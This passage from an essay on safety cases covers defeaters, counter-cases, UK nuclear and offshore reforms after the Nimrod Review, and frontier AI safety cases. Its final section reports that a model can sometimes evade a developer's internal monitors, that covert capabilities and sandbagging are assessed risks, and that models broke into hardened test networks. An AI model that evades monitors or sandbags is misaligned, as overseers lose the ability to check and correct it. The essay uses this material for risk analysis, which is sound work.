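Engineers who accept Leveson's point about bias can still use arguments and write objections into the safety case. A recorded reason why a claim might be false is called a defeater, a term from philosophers who study reasoning from incomplete evidence. The idea is older than safety cases. Hawkins traces the common notations for safety arguments to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who described in the 1950s how people support a claim they can't prove. He included "rebuttals", the circumstances in which the claim would not hold. Basic GSN has no symbol for rebuttals, although researchers have since proposed extensions to the notation.

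An engineer using defeaters takes one claim at a time and writes down whatever could make it wrong. A defeater can be a problem with the evidence, the step from the evidence to the claim, or the claim itself. Somebody then has to answer each defeater with evidence, change the system so that the defeater no longer applies, or leave it open where readers can see it.

Consider the claim that a fuel fire in the Nimrod's dry bay was improbable. According to the manual, the safety case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at once in a million flying hours. An engineer in 2005 could have recorded these defeaters:

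| What it attacks | Defeater | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | Couplings leak much more often than that | Count the leaks in the maintenance records |
| The step to the claim | Fuel might get into the bay without a coupling leaking | Trace where an overflow from the blow-off valve goes |
| The claim itself | The duct may be hot for the whole flight, with bare metal showing | Ask a flight engineer and inspect the duct |

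The first defeater would have been quick to check. Even if "once in a million hours" applied to each coupling separately, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year should have had only about four leaks a year. The manual, citing the review, reports 30 leaks in 1988. The engineer could not have rebutted this defeater, so the rating would have had to change.

The defeater about the overflow is probably the most valuable of the three. Even a correct leak rate would not have supported the claim, because fuel could also get in another way. An auditor who checked only the figures would have missed this.

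Nobody can list every way a claim might be wrong, so answering all the recorded defeaters shows only that the claim survives the objections people thought of. An author can also choose easy defeaters. Someone who believes that an aircraft is safe may write down three objections that have good answers and never think of one that doesn't.

Hawkins tries to deal with this through timing. In his method, the author develops one level of the argument, then looks for challenges, decides how to deal with them and does the necessary work before starting the next level. For the infusion pump, the first level divides the safety claim into the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A challenger might ask at this point whether the hazard log has left anything out, such as an electric shock. If it has, the team can correct the design before building three more levels of argument on the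 mistake.

Hawkins also separates the argument about risk from the argument for trusting the evidence. Otherwise, writers tend to mix details of staff training and test procedures into the explanation of how a pump avoids an overdose, which makes the document long and hides the important part. He thinks this partly explains the lack of focus that Haddon-Cave found.

This is a sensible way to write a safety case, but the author has to look for most of the challenges, and an independent reviewer comes in only after several rounds. Leveson's objection therefore still applies to a large part of the work, because someone who has just built a claim is not the best person to try to refute it.

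In a counter-case, a person or team other than the safety case's author writes the strongest possible argument that the system is unsafe, and the decision-maker reads both. Haddon-Cave's comparison with a court case fits here, because a court hears from a barrister on each side. BAE Systems wrote the Nimrod's safety case and the IPT had a role something like a judge's, but nobody argued the other side. Nobody had told QinetiQ, the independent adviser, to argue that the aircraft was dangerous.

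A counter-case adds expense and could produce long lists of remote dangers, since its writers have no reason to leave any out. The decision-maker would still need Haddon-Cave's principle of proportionality to decide which ones deserve attention.

Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) apply a related standard in *DesCert*, a report on a software project for the US Department of Defense's research agency. They call an assurance case, which can cover security and other properties as well as safety, "efficient" if a sceptical reviewer can easily find its flaws by examining individual steps, without testing the whole system. If reviewers find no flaws in such a case, that is a good reason to trust it. A signed statement that the risks are managed is very inefficient by this standard, because a reviewer who doubts it has to redo the analysis. The standard suits software better than old aircraft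 because software engineers can state many of their claims precisely enough for a computer to check.

### What research has found

Researchers have collected a lot of opinion about safety cases but little evidence of their effects. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) compares how six British industries use them: car making, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. An expert in each industry reviewed the literature between January and March 2011, and two other experts checked each review. The team then discussed the findings with people from industry and healthcare at a workshop. Sujan and colleagues acknowledged that such quick reviews could miss information or reflect the reviewers' own opinions.

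They concluded that hospitals might do best to use a safety case as "an exposition of risk", rather than to show a regulator that their care was acceptably safe. This comes close to supporting Haddon-Cave's position, which is notable because Kelly was one of the authors. Their reasons were partly specific to healthcare, though. Hospitals had less experience of managing safety systematically, and the authors feared that staff would see the safety case as one more document to produce for a regulator. The study didn't measure outcomes, so it can't show whether an exposition of risk would make patients safer. The authors asked for more research on the effectiveness and cost of safety cases.

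Five years later the evidence had hardly improved. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found "almost no research" that systematically tested the claims people make for the method, and called the evidence for its value poor. The main study of effectiveness, completed by Rinehart and colleagues in 2017, relied on published literature and interviews in which people described their own work. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Habli, Alexander and Hawkins all worked at York, which has done more than almost any other university to promote safety cases, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem.

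Some claims about assurance cases are too vague to test. One of the seven that Rinehart's team extracted was that assurance cases "are successful where suitable". If a safety case fails, a supporter can always say it wasn't suitable there.

Habli and colleagues explain why better evidence is so hard to get. Companies keep most safety cases confidential, and few would pay to produce one system's safety documents twice, once by each method, so that researchers could compare them. The serious accidents that a safety case should prevent are also rare, so a researcher could wait decades to see a difference. Most other safety activities have the same problem, so the lack of evidence is not a reason to prefer Leveson's alternative over Kelly's. There also seems to be no better reason to trust defeaters.

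The paper calls for studies that compare safety cases with the alternatives in a known setting and examine how any benefit arises. It advises against asking simply whether safety cases work, because a safety case always has some effect, if only by using money that could have paid for something else. If engineers benefit mainly by coming to understand their own system, for instance, software that wrote the argument for them would save time but remove the benefit. Having an outside consultant write it would have a similar effect, which gives Haddon-Cave's "home-grown" principle some theoretical support.

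### How to test the name

Neither the 2016 review nor the 2021 paper tested the effect of renaming a safety case, but the competing views lead to different predictions that an experiment could compare. If Haddon-Cave was right, authors who set out to show that risks are managed should find more dangers than authors who set out to show that a system is safe. Kelly's view implies that authors should do better if they must write out an argument, whichever claim they are defending. Leveson's view implies that neither change would help much unless somebody tries to show that the system is unsafe.

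Researchers could give 128 safety engineers the same file of drawings, maintenance records and crew interviews for an old aircraft, with ten dangers hidden in it. Each engineer would have a day to write a report. A random half would write a "safety case" showing that the aircraft was safe, and the others a "risk case" showing that its risks were managed. Separately, a random half would write out an argument, while the rest would list the hazards and confirm that each was under control. In the last hour, half of the engineers, again chosen at random, would write the strongest case they could that the aircraft was dangerous, while the others checked their own work. The researchers would count the hidden dangers and false alarms in each report.

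Each of the eight combinations of instructions would go to 16 engineers. Because the researchers would assign the three instructions independently, every comparison would use all 128 people, 64 on each side. Suppose the number of dangers each engineer finds has a standard deviation of about two. For an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one danger at the 5% significance level, the usual formula gives 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 1², or about 63 people on each side. The experiment would therefore be large enough to detect a change in the average from four dangers found to five, but could easily miss a smaller one.

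In a second experiment, researchers could give the finished reports to reviewers and count how many of the missing dangers the reviewers noticed. This would address Rae's open question more directly by showing whether a well-written argument helps reviewers find a gap or persuades them there isn't one.

Neither experiment would reproduce the conditions in which the Nimrod's safety case went wrong, because the participants would have no fee to collect, no budget to protect and no thirty-year belief that the aircraft was safe. Rae suspected that custom and culture might "swamp" any effect of how people present the evidence. He also noted that organisations often introduce safety cases as part of sweeping reforms, which makes the effect of the safety cases hard to isolate. Similarly, if the ministry had adopted the name "risk case" in 2010 and safety had improved, nobody could have said whether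 the name, the new regulator or the duty holders were responsible.

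## Short, in-house cases in the nuclear and offshore industries

Without such experiments, two civil industries provide a rougher test of the SHAPED principles. British nuclear operators have had the lessons of Nimrod in their regulator's guidance for years, and offshore operators have had to write safety cases since the 1990s. If good advice were enough to make safety cases short, proportionate and in-house, at least one of these industries should be producing such cases by now.

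### Nimrod in the nuclear inspectors' guide

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses Britain's nuclear sites. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. Until June 2026, inspectors judged adequacy using ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), which reprints Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings and Kelly's seven traps in an appendix. ONR told inspectors to ask operators how they had applied these lessons.

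Another appendix lists faults that ONR's inspectors had found in safety cases, many of which resemble those in the Nimrod safety case. Some cases resembled technical dissertations and were little help to the people running the plant. Some included details in the main document when a reference would have been enough. Some based the assessment of ageing plants on the original design and took too little account of wear.

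ONR drew a subtler lesson in its inspection guide *LC14 Safety Documentation* (2019). The Ministry of Defence's process for producing safety cases had appeared robust and included independent assessment, but organisational and cultural problems undermined it. ONR therefore wants operators to treat the process like an engineered safety system, by working out how each step could fail and what would catch the failure. It is particularly concerned about common cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. For example, a flood might stop both a pump and its backup. Similarly, a tight deadline can rush a safety case's author, checker and independent reviewer, so that the three together give little more protection than one.

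### Eight qualities and six principles

In the 2022 guide, ONR described a good safety case in terms of eight qualities. They overlap with SHAPED less than one might expect.

| ONR's quality | What it asks for | Nearest SHAPED principle |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible | Users can find the case, follow it and trace claims to evidence | Accessible; easy to understand |
| Valid | It describes the plant as it is now | None, though home-grown authors should help |
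| Complete | It covers all activities, operating modes and faults that matter for safety | None |
| Evidential | Verifiable evidence supports its claims | None |
| Robust | The plant follows good practice, with layers of protection, and the evidence matches the hazard | Proportionate, in part |
| Integrated | It covers the other plants and services that this one depends on | None |
| Balanced | It is open about uncertainty and weakness | None |
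| Forward looking | It allows for ageing, waste and decommissioning | None |

SHAPED's most serious omissions are "complete" and "evidential". The Nimrod's safety case failed on both, and a short, clear safety case that a team wrote itself could fail on them too.

ONR's list also has gaps. None of its eight qualities concerns length, the quantity of paper or who writes the case. Elsewhere in the guide, ONR listed excessive detail as a common problem and wanted the managers who run a plant to own its safety case, as more than a "figure head" role. But an inspector who went through the eight qualities would find several reasons to ask for more text and hardly any to ask for less.

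### Preparation

In 2014 the Safety Case Forum, where nuclear operators share their methods, published *Right First Time Safety Cases*, a guide to writing usable safety cases. The guide adopted Haddon-Cave's six principles and added a seventh, Preparation, to make PSHAPED.

Preparation matters because a team often determines the length of a safety case before writing any of it. Engineers without a plan work out what they need to prove as they write, and they seldom delete the exploratory pages. ONR similarly advised operators with large projects to begin with a strategy that lists every document they intend to produce. ONR thought the list would help them find gaps early, and it should help them find duplicates too.

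The Safety Case Forum reissued the guide in March 2020. Its guidance is only advisory, but ONR representatives attend the forum's meetings, and the forum hopes all its members will eventually adopt its methods.

The one-page summaries used at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, as described by Forbes, are a good example of what operators can achieve this way. They are succinct enough for front-line staff, and other operators and regulators have shown interest in them. However, the summary is an extra document, and the full safety case behind it can remain as long as it was.

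### The Nuclear Regulatory Review

By 2025 the Prime Minister had commissioned a taskforce to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety. Its head, the economist John Fingleton (2025), reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that safety cases had become longer and increasingly complex. They consumed "huge resources" at the companies that wrote them and were harder for regulators to review. He also thought people could no longer "see the wood for the trees", the same phrase Haddon-Cave had used about military safety cases 16 years earlier.

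Fingleton found that some operators and some regulators hired consultants to cope with complicated safety cases, which sustained "a consultancy ecosystem that thrives on complexity". He thought the problem was acute in defence, where the nuclear safety regulator relied heavily on contractors. One firm could therefore write a safety case and another assess it without the operator or the regulator learning much about the plant.

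On proportionality, he reported many costly precautions that went far beyond ALARP, partly because companies guessed what the regulator would want. One company told him it had decided against modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like the change, but the regulator said that nobody had asked.

Fingleton states these findings more confidently than his evidence supports. He gives no average length or price for a safety case. His most striking figure, "tens of thousands of pages", covers safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications together. His clearest example of cost is a dispute about asbestos at the Winfrith reactor site, where a change of regulator led to a second licence and duplicate records without changing how anyone did the work. The delay lasted 12 months and cost about £8.5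 million in all. He also kept the consultation responses anonymous so that people would speak openly, which is understandable, but it means readers can't check how many respondents shared a complaint.

Fingleton and Haddon-Cave also had different motives. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents because he thought long ones hid dangers, whereas Fingleton's main task was to make construction faster and cheaper. These aims are compatible if operators cut only repetition, but they conflict if an operator saves money by skipping the analysis that would have found the blow-off valve. Fingleton said that he did not intend to weaken safety and expected simpler processes to improve it, but a company behind schedule might cut necessary analysis along with the repetition.

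He recommended that operators and regulators "reset" safety cases by March 2026, making them shorter and returning them to their original purpose as documents that operators use. The people closest to the hazards would lead the removal of redundant checks. This sensibly extends the home-grown principle, since a maintenance engineer is well placed to know which checks have never found anything, though the engineer may not know which of those checks guard against something very rare.

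### ONR's reset

ONR responded in June 2026 with an announcement headed *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*. It replaced two of its guides with one, *Safety cases* (2026), and said it wanted safety cases to be practical documents for operators rather than paperwork produced mainly to satisfy a regulator.

The new guide lists nine qualities. "Intelligible" has become "usable" and "valid" has become "accurate". ONR has also added "implementable", meaning that the safety case brings together the operating limits, maintenance, training and other measures that staff have to put into practice. ONR now asks for "succinct" language. It lets operators reuse assessments written under other laws, and treats needless repetition of such work as a sign of a poor safety case. Operators should also say where they have used artificial intelligence to draft text, build arguments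 or analyse safety.

These changes are useful but modest. ONR states in its revision note that it has made no "fundamental changes in the standards expected", apart from the new material on artificial intelligence. An operator could reasonably conclude that it still needs all the evidence it needed before. ONR has not set a target for length or a method of measuring it. The old guide to safety cases was 39 pages and the new one is about 44, although it also replaces the separate guide to the safety reviews that operators normally carry out every ten years.

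Appendix A still lists the twelve shortcomings and seven traps. However, in shortening the guide, ONR dropped its adage that inspectors should "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". The guide still warns against an underlying assumption of safety, but the adage was useful because it was short, memorable and directed at exactly the mistake the Nimrod team had made.

ONR also consulted on the broader principles behind the guide from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

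The industry still needed a reset 17 years after the Nimrod Review, mainly because earlier reforms had described a good safety case without changing the consequences of writing a long one. One reform, ONR's "right first time" concept, may even have made matters worse. Under it, an operator should find and correct the faults in a safety case before submitting it. The Safety Case Forum used the same phrase in the title of its guide, but Fingleton named the desire for "right first time" success as a frequent cause of excessive caution. The surest way to get a document accepted at the first attempt is to answer every question that anybody might ask.

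### Offshore safety cases

Britain's offshore industry has the same complaint. In June 2026 the Hazards Forum, which brings together people from high-hazard industries, invited about 30 senior practitioners and regulators to discuss whether Fingleton's diagnosis applied outside the nuclear sector. Its account of the meeting, *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, says that offshore safety cases are between 400 and 800 pages long and that very few of the workers they are supposed to protect will ever read one.

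At two minutes a page, a worker would need about 13 hours to read the shortest of these and 27 to read the longest, or between one and just over two 12-hour shifts. The range is plausible, but the Hazards Forum does not say how many safety cases anyone counted or how it knows who reads them. The figure is best treated as an estimate by experienced people who already thought the documents were too long.

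Low readership also does not necessarily mean that a case has failed. A crane operator does not need to read the calculations for a gas explosion, as long as the crane's operating instructions include the right limits. It would be more worrying if the supervisors who decide whether to keep working with a broken fire pump had never read the pages about that pump.

The Hazards Forum wants companies to return the safety case to the people who operate the plant. It cites two models from the nuclear industry. Sellafield, the large nuclear site in Cumbria, presents its supporting evidence at three levels of detail for three audiences. The Low Level Waste Repository has digital safety cases, in which a change to one system carries through to the others. Continuous updating has a drawback, because inspectors need a fixed version to assess. The forum thinks industry and regulators should solve this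 problem together.

Evidence about who writes offshore safety cases is no firmer. TÜV Rheinland's report that most companies hired a consultant is a practitioner's impression. Its slides cite no survey, and TÜV Rheinland itself sells safety services.

### The case for long documents

The best argument for long safety cases is that a reader can check only what somebody has written down. A typical nuclear claim, used as an example by ONR, is that the fuel keeps its radioactive products contained in normal operation and anticipated faults. To check this, a reviewer may need the temperature calculations, the validation of the software that produced them, test results, and records from similar fuel. ONR says important claims usually need several kinds of evidence, and each kind makes the case longer.

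Nuclear plants also outlast the people who design them. An engineer who wants to modify a valve in 2056 may need to know why somebody chose it in 2026, and there may be nobody left to ask. The need for completeness makes safety cases longer still. If a short safety case does not mention flooding, its readers can't tell whether the authors considered flooding and dismissed it or never thought of it.

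Companies also have a legal reason to keep records. Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a company accused of failing to reduce a risk has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A record of each rejected option, and why it was rejected, is obvious evidence for the defence. Regulators ask for such records too. In its 2022 guide, ONR expected a safety case to "identify and document all the options considered" for reducing risk.

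Defenders of the present system could also point to the British nuclear industry's excellent safety record, which Fingleton acknowledges. This is a weaker argument, for the same reason that thirty years of successful flying were weak evidence that the Nimrod was safe. The record also can't show whether the plants are safe because of their long safety cases or for other reasons.

### A short document on top

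The usual reply is that a safety case can have a short main document for people to read and longer supporting documents for checking the detail. Under ONR's guidance, a top document describes the plant, summarises the main hazards and protective measures, and states whether the risks are ALARP. A manager should be able to understand it without opening anything else. The detailed arguments are in the documents below it, with calculations, test results and maintenance records at the lowest level.

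This answers most of the arguments for long cases, because it keeps the evidence. Lord Cullen recommended much the same for the railways in 2001, but two decades later ONR still listed overlong top documents among the common problems.

A layered safety case can also fail in ways that a single document would not. ONR describes an early section that assumes, without support, that two safety systems are too far apart for one fire to destroy both. Later sections treat the assumption as fact. A brief summary makes this mistake harder to notice, because words such as "assumed" and "probably" are easy to cut.

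The layers may not fit together either. Operators typically approve each document separately, and ONR found that they could fail to test whether the complete safety case was fit for purpose. ONR suggested asking the main users to try it out.

### Why safety cases grow back

The strongest pressure to add pages is probably that an omission costs the author far more than an unnecessary page. Suppose a page costs £500 to write and check, and leaving it out creates a one in 1,000 chance of a regulator's question that delays the project by a week, at a cost of £1 million. The expected cost of leaving the page out is £1,000, so it goes in. The same reasoning applies to thousands of other pages. Nobody takes into account the burden on a supervisor who later has to search them all in a hurry.

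This pressure affects honest, competent people as much as anyone else, and it also affects an operator that does all its own writing. Consultants who charge for their time have no reason to resist it, but removing them would not be enough because, in Fingleton's account, complexity helped to create the demand for them.

Inconsistent regulation makes it worse. Participants at the Hazards Forum said that inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation at different times, and that operators who ask for clarity are sometimes told that only a court can settle the point. An author who doesn't know which inspector will read the safety case has to write for the strictest one.

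ALARP also lacks a clear stopping point. ONR has numerical targets for risk, and its inspectors normally stop pressing for improvements once a risk is below the lower level. The operator must still do more if it is reasonably practicable, so it may have to keep justifying itself after the inspector has stopped examining the subject. The Hazards Forum proposes that one line of justification should be enough for risks this low. That would remove many pages with little loss of safety, as long as somebody had first checked that the risk really was so low. Without that check, the Nimrod's fuel leak would have qualified for a one-line justification because it was rated "improbable".

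Finally, adding text is much easier than deleting it. New requirements add to the old ones instead of replacing them, and companies avoid revising a safety case because revision reopens questions they had settled with the regulator. Engineers look responsible when they add a paragraph after an incident, but they may have to defend a deletion after the next one.

A simpler obstacle to home-grown safety cases is a shortage of people to write them. The British nuclear industry employs almost 100,000 people, but it is losing experience faster than it can replace it, according to the Hazards Forum. Fingleton thinks a lack of qualified staff leads to overcautious decisions. A company that dismisses its consultants before it has enough experienced engineers of its own could therefore end up with a longer safety case than the one it used to buy.

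## What the risk case implies for the content of frontier AI safety cases

Nuclear and offshore operators have had decades to work out what belongs in a safety case. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have been seriously interested in safety cases only since about 2024. They are still deciding whether to use them to argue that a model is safe or to describe how it could cause harm and what they are doing about it.

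### Where AI safety cases came from

Much of the early work on AI safety cases came from the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) based its definition of a safety case on the Ministry of Defence's 2007 safety standard, so AI researchers inherited the wording that Haddon-Cave had tried to replace. The paper also kept the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system.

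They sketched a safety case for a model that anyone could use through a free online account. The developer would count the risk as unacceptable if the model had at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. No company could confirm a figure that small from experience, because doing so at 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The sketch therefore relies on an inability argument, which is an argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing.

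*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. The developer first describes the easiest ways an attacker could use the model to do serious harm. In one example, a technical non-expert uses it to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then picks test tasks that stand in for the attack, such as hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve hidden text. If the model fails these tasks, the developer argues that it could not do anything harder.

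The template also includes defeaters and a promise to revise the safety case if new kinds of attack appear. Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument because it was the simplest and best understood. They mentioned that a developer could instead argue that existing safeguards would stop the model from doing harm (control), or that the model could do harm but consistently won't (trustworthiness).

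### Criticism from York

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is a later critique of this work from the University of York, where Kelly and McDermid developed much of the thinking on safety cases. It cites the Nimrod Review for the term "paper safety", for ALARP and for the history of the risk case. It warns that AI safety cases could become paper safety if developers write them only to confirm a decision to release a model.

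Their main complaint is that developers usually start the safety case too late. Most of the AI work they reviewed justifies a release by testing the finished model. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". An AI safety case should likewise cover earlier choices, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data.

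Feakins and colleagues also found weaknesses in individual proposals. Goemans and colleagues give evidence for one claim, about new kinds of cyberattack, but don't explain why that evidence is enough. Other researchers suggested turning safety arguments into fixed standards, although safety cases exist partly to avoid rigid rules. Some count only catastrophes as relevant harm, and one group defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard on that definition, since safety engineers call any potential source of harm a hazard.

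The Nimrod's safety case supports the complaint about timing because it came far too late to influence the design. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability after paying to train a model is in a similar position, and has an incentive to explain the danger away.

The point about the missing argument also seems right. Goemans and colleagues' evidence is that the developer will monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case and respond. This supports the claim that the developer will notice and react, which is weaker than the claim that the risk is acceptable.

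Feakins and colleagues are less convincing about risk cases. They criticise an influential 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and others for suggesting that reviewers read risk cases alongside safety cases, on the grounds that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence had rejected risk cases. But the ministry rejected the name, adopted most of the principles and at first even accepted the definition. Clymer's group also seems to have used the term differently, to mean a second document arguing that the system is dangerous.

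The case for teaching AI developers the general method is stronger than the case for teaching them any particular notation. By 2014, about three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case based on Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), yet the Military Aviation Authority commissioned a study soon afterwards because too many safety cases had no coherent argument. Habli found in 2021 that almost nobody had tested whether safety cases work, so their use in other industries is only a modest reason for AI companies to adopt them.

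In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, urged developers to publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He thought safety cases had bad "epistemic effects", meaning roughly that they lead people to worse beliefs. His objection is close to Haddon-Cave's. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already collects evidence about risk throughout development.

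### What developers publish now

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had begun publishing reports of this kind by the end of 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a trial report on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. They concluded that the risk of misalignment contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published a full report in February 2026 and another, its *Risk Report* (2026), in August. The company publishes them every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

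Developers also publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI published a much shorter page, *Safety overview* (2026), alongside its system card for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind publishes model cards. Feakins and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both refer to safety cases.

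The table compares three of these documents. The entries for likely readers are inferences from how the companies wrote them.

| | Anthropic's Risk Report, August 2026 | Anthropic's system card, September 2026 | OpenAI's safety overview, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 186 pages | Detailed test results behind an executive summary | Under 1,000 words, with a link to the system card |
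| Main claim | The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low" | The same, and the model needs safeguards against biological and cyber misuse | The model has reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, and OpenAI has strengthened its protections |
| Likely reader | Specialists and reviewers | Specialists and business customers | Journalists and the public |
| Next version | In three to six months | With the next model | With the next major launch |

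The Risk Report combines the two approaches that divided the safety engineers. Its conclusion is a level of risk, as Haddon-Cave would have wanted, but Anthropic argues for it through eight numbered claims, as Kelly would have. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, abilities they could use without anyone noticing. Anthropic later concedes, in a list of limitations, that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, so readers can weigh the claim against the main reason to doubt it.

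Stating a level of risk also made it easier to report bad news. In August Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An author required to conclude that the models were safe would have had no rating between "safe" and "unsafe" to move to, and might well have kept the old conclusion.

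At 186 pages, the report is not succinct. It seems to have grown quickly, since the contents list of Anthropic's February report ends at about page 102. Padding, which Haddon-Cave blamed for much of the length of military safety cases, doesn't appear to be the cause here. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents, complained about the length but found that almost all of the material was new (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). A busy reader can get the conclusions from the executive summary, which is about four pages long.

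The system also falls short of the document-lite principle. The September system card refers readers to the August report for its misalignment rating. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's November card for the next model presented its alignment risk update "as a delta", meaning a set of changes from an earlier assessment. This avoids repetition, but readers have to piece together several documents to get the full position. As with the Nimrod, there is also a risk that nobody will examine how the separate changes combine.

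Anthropic's reports are much easier to access than the Nimrod's safety case, which staff could see in full at only one terminal. Anyone can download them, although the company redacted an appendix of the February report. Anthropic also records some of its corrections. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, it added page numbers and clarified that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system.

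Anthropic's language is harder to read. One of its claims concerns "diffuse sandbagging caused by known or context-dependent misalignment", where sandbagging means deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's overview is much easier to read, and in it OpenAI plainly admits that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the overview's seven points compare Astra with Sol, and a model can behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. If it attempts half as many harmful actions and each is three times as likely to succeed, the number of successes rises by half.

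Proportionality is the hardest principle to judge, because nobody can rank these dangers with much confidence. Anthropic's report devotes about 60 pages or more to misalignment. It also reveals that the company ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most press coverage led with the misalignment rating instead.

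The filters are a good reason to list controls one by one. The Nimrod's safety case wrongly stated that the aircraft had a fire suppression system, and nobody corrected it. Teams are more likely to discover that a safeguard is switched off if they have to record each one, where it applies and when somebody last checked it.

### A case built on "cannot"

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into a well-secured company network without human help. As evidence, the developer reports that the model failed every time testers had it attack such a network.

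The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has run this kind of test. It reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

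GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A developer could truthfully have told its board that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved this range. If it had reused the inability argument for the next model, one successful run would have refuted the argument. The rest of the safety case would not have helped, because the developer would have had no reason to describe what happens when the model can break in.

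Only some of the test's conditions help the developer. The AI Security Institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. But Goemans and colleagues define inability as what a system cannot do "even absent any safeguards", so disabling them was the right way to test the claim. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions give the developer more of an excuse, and it could claim instead that its model cannot beat active defenders. That may be true, but the developer would need a new test to show it.

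Failed attempts are also weaker evidence than they look. A model that succeeds one time in five has about an 11% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. An attacker with the same model could make 20 attempts for less than $3,400, at $168 each, and would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The choice of test also matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation in which the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. Someone could have based an inability argument on the Elite result. Irregular and the institute used different tasks, so their results don't conflict, but Irregular's result would have been a poor guide to the model's performance on Zero Energy.

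OpenAI did not make this mistake. In August it said it could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra, and it confirmed that rating when it released the model in September. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The institute thought its own results supported the rating.

The following entry for GPT-6 Astra is invented, but it uses published facts and follows the pattern of the entry for H73.

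| Risk | Attackers use GPT-6 Astra to break into well-secured networks |
|---|---|
| Can the model do it? | Yes, with safeguards off and nobody defending. It solved Zero Energy in all 11 completed runs, at a median cost of $429. |
| Controls | Training to refuse harmful requests, stricter limits for users flagged as high risk, monitoring, and encryption of stored copies |
| Known weakness | The model can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instruct it to. |
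| Not tested on Zero Energy | The model with its safeguards on; a network with active defenders |
| Rating | Severe. Not shown to be tolerable. Open. |
| Owner | A named executive with the power to withdraw the model |
| Next action | Repeat the test with safeguards on, while a separate team tries to get round them |
| Reopen if | Somebody finds a way past the safeguards, a copy of the model leaks, or attackers use it successfully |

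Before December, the second row might have read "not on any hardened network tested so far". The institute's result changes that row and makes the next action more urgent, but the team still needs the rest of the entry, including the name of the person who has to decide.

The entry could still be badly wrong, because its list of controls might be no more accurate than the Nimrod's. Each control needs evidence that it would stop an attack. That evidence would amount to a control argument, which can also form the basis of a safety case. Cyber ability therefore counts against the inability argument, not against every safety case.

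Developers have already moved some way in this direction. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that the company restricts access to Mythos because it has weaker safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Because the underlying model is the same, limits on its capabilities can't explain why only one version is fit for general release.

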